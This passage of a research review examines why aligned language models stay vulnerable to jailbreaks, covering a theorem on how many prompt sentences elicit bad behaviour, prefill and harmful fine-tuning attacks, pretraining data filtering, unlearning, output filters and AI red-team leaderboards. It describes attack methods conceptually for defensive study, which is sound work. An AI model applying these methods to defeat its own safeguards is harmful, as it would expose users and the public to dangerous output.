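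Suppose α is 0.001 and the prompt has ten sentences, each twice as likely to come from the bad writer. Together they favour the bad writer by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which raises its weight to about 51 percent. Ten more sentences raise it to 99.9 percent. If better training had cut α to one in a million, reaching 51 percent would take 20 sentences instead of 10, and only a weight of exactly zero would not rise at all.

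The theorem turns this into a limit on the length of the prompt. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and assume that the bad writer averages γ or less, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt. They then prove that some prompt brings the whole model's score below γ + ε, and that it needs no more than about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

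sentences. Here β is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the two writers, per sentence. In the example β is log 2, or 0.69, so a prompt of about 15 sentences would bring the model within 0.1 of the bad writer's score.

Common precautions force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts a standing instruction to behave well before the prompt, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system writes 1,000 answers and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker in the example needs ten more sentences. Attacking through a conversation is somewhat harder, because the model's own polite replies count as evidence that the text comes from the good writer.

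Wolf and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody knows how to extract the two writers from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of the bad writer. About three sentences in the copy's style were enough to make the original behave badly too. Across the behaviours they tested, they estimated α at between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and β at as high as 20. At that value of β, a single sentence shifts the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million, so a few sentences could outweigh even the smallest α. These estimates are rough, and the behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so we can't infer from them how easily a prompt would bring out instructions for a weapon.

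### What the theorem assumes

One can write any probability distribution as a mixture, so doing so requires no assumptions. The strong assumptions are that the bad writer stays bad whatever text comes before, and that it remains distinguishable from the good writer however long the text gets.

A small chance of harm doesn't guarantee that a prompt can make harm more likely. If a model writes a harmful sentence one time in 1,000, at random and regardless of what came before, it will eventually do harm, but no prompt can raise the rate. Wolf and colleagues summarise their theorem as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but it covers only behaviour that persists once it has begun.

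Harmful behaviour in current models does tend to persist. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat model often continued a harmful answer that someone else had begun. The theorem assumes a writer that stays bad, and a model that breaks off after harmful text has no such writer. Training models to recover from a harmful start therefore works against that assumption. So far this training has weakened the tendency to continue but has not eliminated it.

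Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked for the shift in weights directly. They gave models prompts with more and more examples of a behaviour and fitted curves to the results. Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they concluded that chat training had lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviour, but that the behaviour came back with enough examples. The mixture account predicts this when α is small but not zero. The result is only moderate support for the account, because formulas not based on such a theory fitted the seven chat models in the main test about equally well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that models reason this way.

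Other evidence suggests that they don't, or not exactly. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the fact that a learner who weighs evidence correctly can't learn anything from data it invents. Suppose it has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and invents results for the next 49. On average, its prediction for patient 100 should be the same as its prediction for patient 51. In some tests on simple artificial data, models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 broke this rule, and their predictions drifted as they invented more data.

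This counts against the simplest version of the arithmetic, in which every sentence is a separate piece of evidence worth a fixed 2 to 1. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the two writers can be arbitrarily complicated. The formula for α_s only applies the definition of conditional probability to a mixture. We still don't know whether a given model contains a bad writer of the required kind, or how strongly a sentence can favour it.

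The size of β also matters in practice. If the bad writer's weight were one in a trillion and the most telling sentence shifted the odds by only 1 percent, the attacker would need about 2,800 sentences, and a product that accepted only short prompts would be safe from this attack. Wolf and colleagues mention length limits as a possible guardrail, but they estimate that three sentences are enough for Llama 2, so a limit strict enough to stop the attack would probably be too short to be practical.

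### From the model to its filters

The theorem concerns a model on its own. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) try to extend its pessimistic conclusion to the filters around the model. Alignment that only reweights a model's possible answers leaves all of them possible, and they argue that a filter with limited computing time can't recognise everything harmful that a more powerful model might write. In their experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell as the filters got more computation, but levelled off above zero.

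The experiments add little to the argument. They used a keyword rule to identify harmful answers, so some of the answers they counted may be harmless text containing an alarming word. Showing that the failure rate is above zero is also a weak conclusion, since it holds whether a system fails once in ten requests or once in a trillion.

For narrow systems, moreover, a guarantee against every possible prompt already exists. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a general model, L, with a small guide model, G, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. The general model proposes an answer y, with N tokens, to the prompt x. The guide then estimates how probable the answer is without seeing the prompt. The system releases the answer only if L's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where k sets the tolerance.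 After T rejected proposals it declines to answer. The probability that the whole system, M, gives the answer y therefore satisfies

$$M(y\mid x)\le T\cdot 2^{kN}\cdot G(y).$$

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit. For example, if the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a 50-token off-topic answer, with k at 5 and a single attempt, the limit is 0.32⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²⁵. If the guide assigns each token 0.05, as it might for an answer on the permitted subject, the limit is above 1 and has no effect.

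The guarantee covers one answer at a time. A harmful answer can be worded in too many ways for Emde and colleagues to add up the limits for all of them, so they check a sample of off-topic texts. They tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. A general assistant has no permitted subject that excludes everything harmful, and even a guide model trained on medical text might assign a fairly high probability to an answer about fatal doses. Still, the method is a counterexample to the claim that every useful system can be broken by some prompt.

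### Changing what the model learns

The theorem also would not apply if the weight were zero, and the most direct way to achieve that is never to train the model on the harmful material. Lian and colleagues attributed the weakness to pretraining but did not test this by varying the pretraining data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data to keep models from learning about biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove documents on dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged every document with at least two suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main corpus. The milder filter used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the data for the last phase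 of training, and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

The researchers measured the knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. A model can score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four options, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately instead of showing the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their other abilities showed no loss.

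The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still substantially resisted this training. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps.

For this kind of knowledge, the weakness comes from the training corpus, and a developer can avoid it by changing the corpus. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference between them.

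The result has limits that matter for real products. Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied to them, and they did well on the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining, prevented this, but no defence held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. The models were also small base models without chat training, so the experiment shows that they lacked knowledge, not that they were better at refusing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. They expect finding good data to be harder, since the WMDP material alone cost over $200,000 to make.

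Researchers also went further and taught the models false biology. This failed to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong texts taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

### Why filtering suits facts better than judgement

Filtering has done much less to improve models' conduct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested versions of one of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

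They suspect that the difference lies in how much precise information a behaviour requires. A laboratory procedure contains details that nobody could guess and that appear in few documents, so dropping those documents from the training data removes the model's knowledge of the procedure. Insulting someone, or agreeing to a bad request, takes no special information. A model that has never seen an insult may also be worse at recognising one. This hypothesis fits the results on both sides.

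Moral judgement is even less suited to filtering. A model learns what betrayal is from novels and court reports, and it needs that knowledge to advise someone who has been betrayed. Prejudice raises a different problem, because a stereotype can emerge from millions of sentences that each look harmless. A clumsy filter can also make matters worse. Haq and Saldías noted that existing filters disproportionately remove African American language.

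Filtering can also fail for facts, when a dangerous fact follows from useful ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model in this world should be able to tell a patient about a drug's side effects but refuse to name a drug that would cause a particular injury. They trained small models on different versions of the data, taught them all to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked them.

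| Pretraining data | Attack success when the attacker starts the answer | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mention of harmful effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful answers removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

A model that has learned that a particular drug causes heart failure can name that drug when asked what causes heart failure, even if no training text stated the fact in that order. Removing every mention of harmful effects prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed a whole subject, but it did little damage to other skills because few of them depend on that subject. A more capable model might be better at inferring the missing facts from the biology that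 remains.

### Safety verdicts during pretraining

The last row of the table is a method that Li and colleagues call safety reflection pretraining. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, had a small classifier label each passage safe or unsafe, and inserted the label after the passage. They also inserted a stop signal after each unsafe passage. The model learns to label text throughout pretraining, and later labels its own answers in the same way. The method resembles recovery training but starts much earlier.

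The method was tested on ordinary text, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens from educational web pages. The model that learned to give verdicts during pretraining recognised 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for one that learned only afterwards, but it raised slightly more false alarms. It was also less likely to stop giving verdicts under attack. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, its attack success rate was 7 percent, compared with more than 75 percent for each of two models without the method.

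But the 7 percent depends on a developer who controls both the fine-tuning and how the model is run. In that test, the developer added a few safety examples to the customer's data and made each answer begin with a verdict. Nobody can enforce these measures on an open-weight model. Without them, the rate after harmful fine-tuning rose to 79.5 percent, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from 0 to about 21 percent. The method seems to make the model's safe behavior harder to remove, but an attacker with full access can still remove it.

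### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Pretraining is too expensive to repeat whenever a developer finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model, so developers try to delete the knowledge with unlearning methods. A common method scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text while holding them steady on other text.

Circuit breaking works in roughly this way, and *Deep Ignorance* contains an unusually clean test of it. On ordinary questions about dangerous biology, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on general encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't improve. Both were fine-tuned on the same text, so the dangerous knowledge can't have come from it and must have already been in the circuit-broken model.

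More recent work gives little reason for optimism. In May 2026, Atil and colleagues cited several studies that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little targeted training. Their own method for removing dangerous knowledge did better than two older ones on three of four models. They score each model from 0 to 1, and a high score requires both little dangerous knowledge and good general knowledge. Untreated models scored 0.27 to 0.30, and the three models on which the method did better scored 0.33 to 0.43 after treatment. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero after treatment, apparently because its general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. Even a high score would not show that the dangerous knowledge is gone, because a model could still contain it without giving the answers when tested.

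### Training on reasons

Filtering can't supply good judgement, so developers have to teach it. One approach is to train a model on the reasons for good conduct and hope that it applies them in situations the training didn't cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports some success. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from acting, the models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

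That last comparison is the most useful because it suggests why so much safety training fails to carry over. A model can learn the cases without learning what they have in common. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since safety examples with explanations reduced attack success much more than ordinary ones.

By contrast, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training frequently fails to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since the first describes methods that worked in particular experiments and Lindsey describes what usually happens.

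The test in *Teaching Claude Why* measured how the models behave on their own, not whether a determined user could persuade them to misbehave. A rate of about zero also doesn't rule out rare failures.

### What system safeguards add

A filter around a model can succeed where the model's training fails, because the filter makes different mistakes from the model. An output filter that never sees the prompt is particularly hard to persuade, as is the guide model in domain certification, because the attacker's arguments don't reach either of them. Other safeguards read the model's reasoning before it answers. A developer can also replace a filter after an attack without retraining the model.

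Filtering does not change the model's parameters. The model keeps the same knowledge and the same tendency to yield to certain prompts, so the protection lasts only as long as every request has to pass through the filter.

Safeguards and filtered pretraining can work together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information it is given, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would then be an advantage.

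### Three views of the remedy

Lian and colleagues think that lasting safety will require new architectures, but their study provides little support for this. The filtering experiment removed dangerous knowledge without changing the architecture. Wolf's theorem applies to any system that assigns probabilities to text, so a new architecture would help only if it removed the bad writer or stopped prompts from favouring it. Lian and colleagues may be right, but they have not yet named a design that anyone could test.

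Qi and colleagues argue for deeper training, and their evidence is better. Training on their recovery examples made several attacks much less successful with little loss of usefulness, though the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

FAR.AI is the most optimistic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, and that other developers already use those defences in their products. It calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". The two systems that withstood its tests are good evidence that a company can stop known attacks if it invests enough. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard built from such defences, but it warns that meeting the standard doesn't certify a system as secure. Its tests also left out the strongest adaptive attacks. The UK AI Security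 Institute, which gave its experts more freedom, found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested up to late 2025.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because FAR.AI is discussing hosted products and known attacks, while the other two groups are discussing the model itself. For a hosted chatbot, making jailbreaks rare and difficult may be enough, and only FAR.AI's approach has shown results. An open-weight model with real expertise in dangerous biology is much harder to secure, because its users can remove the filters and undo the training. Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model is the only measure that has held up well against fine-tuning, but it would also remove the expertise.
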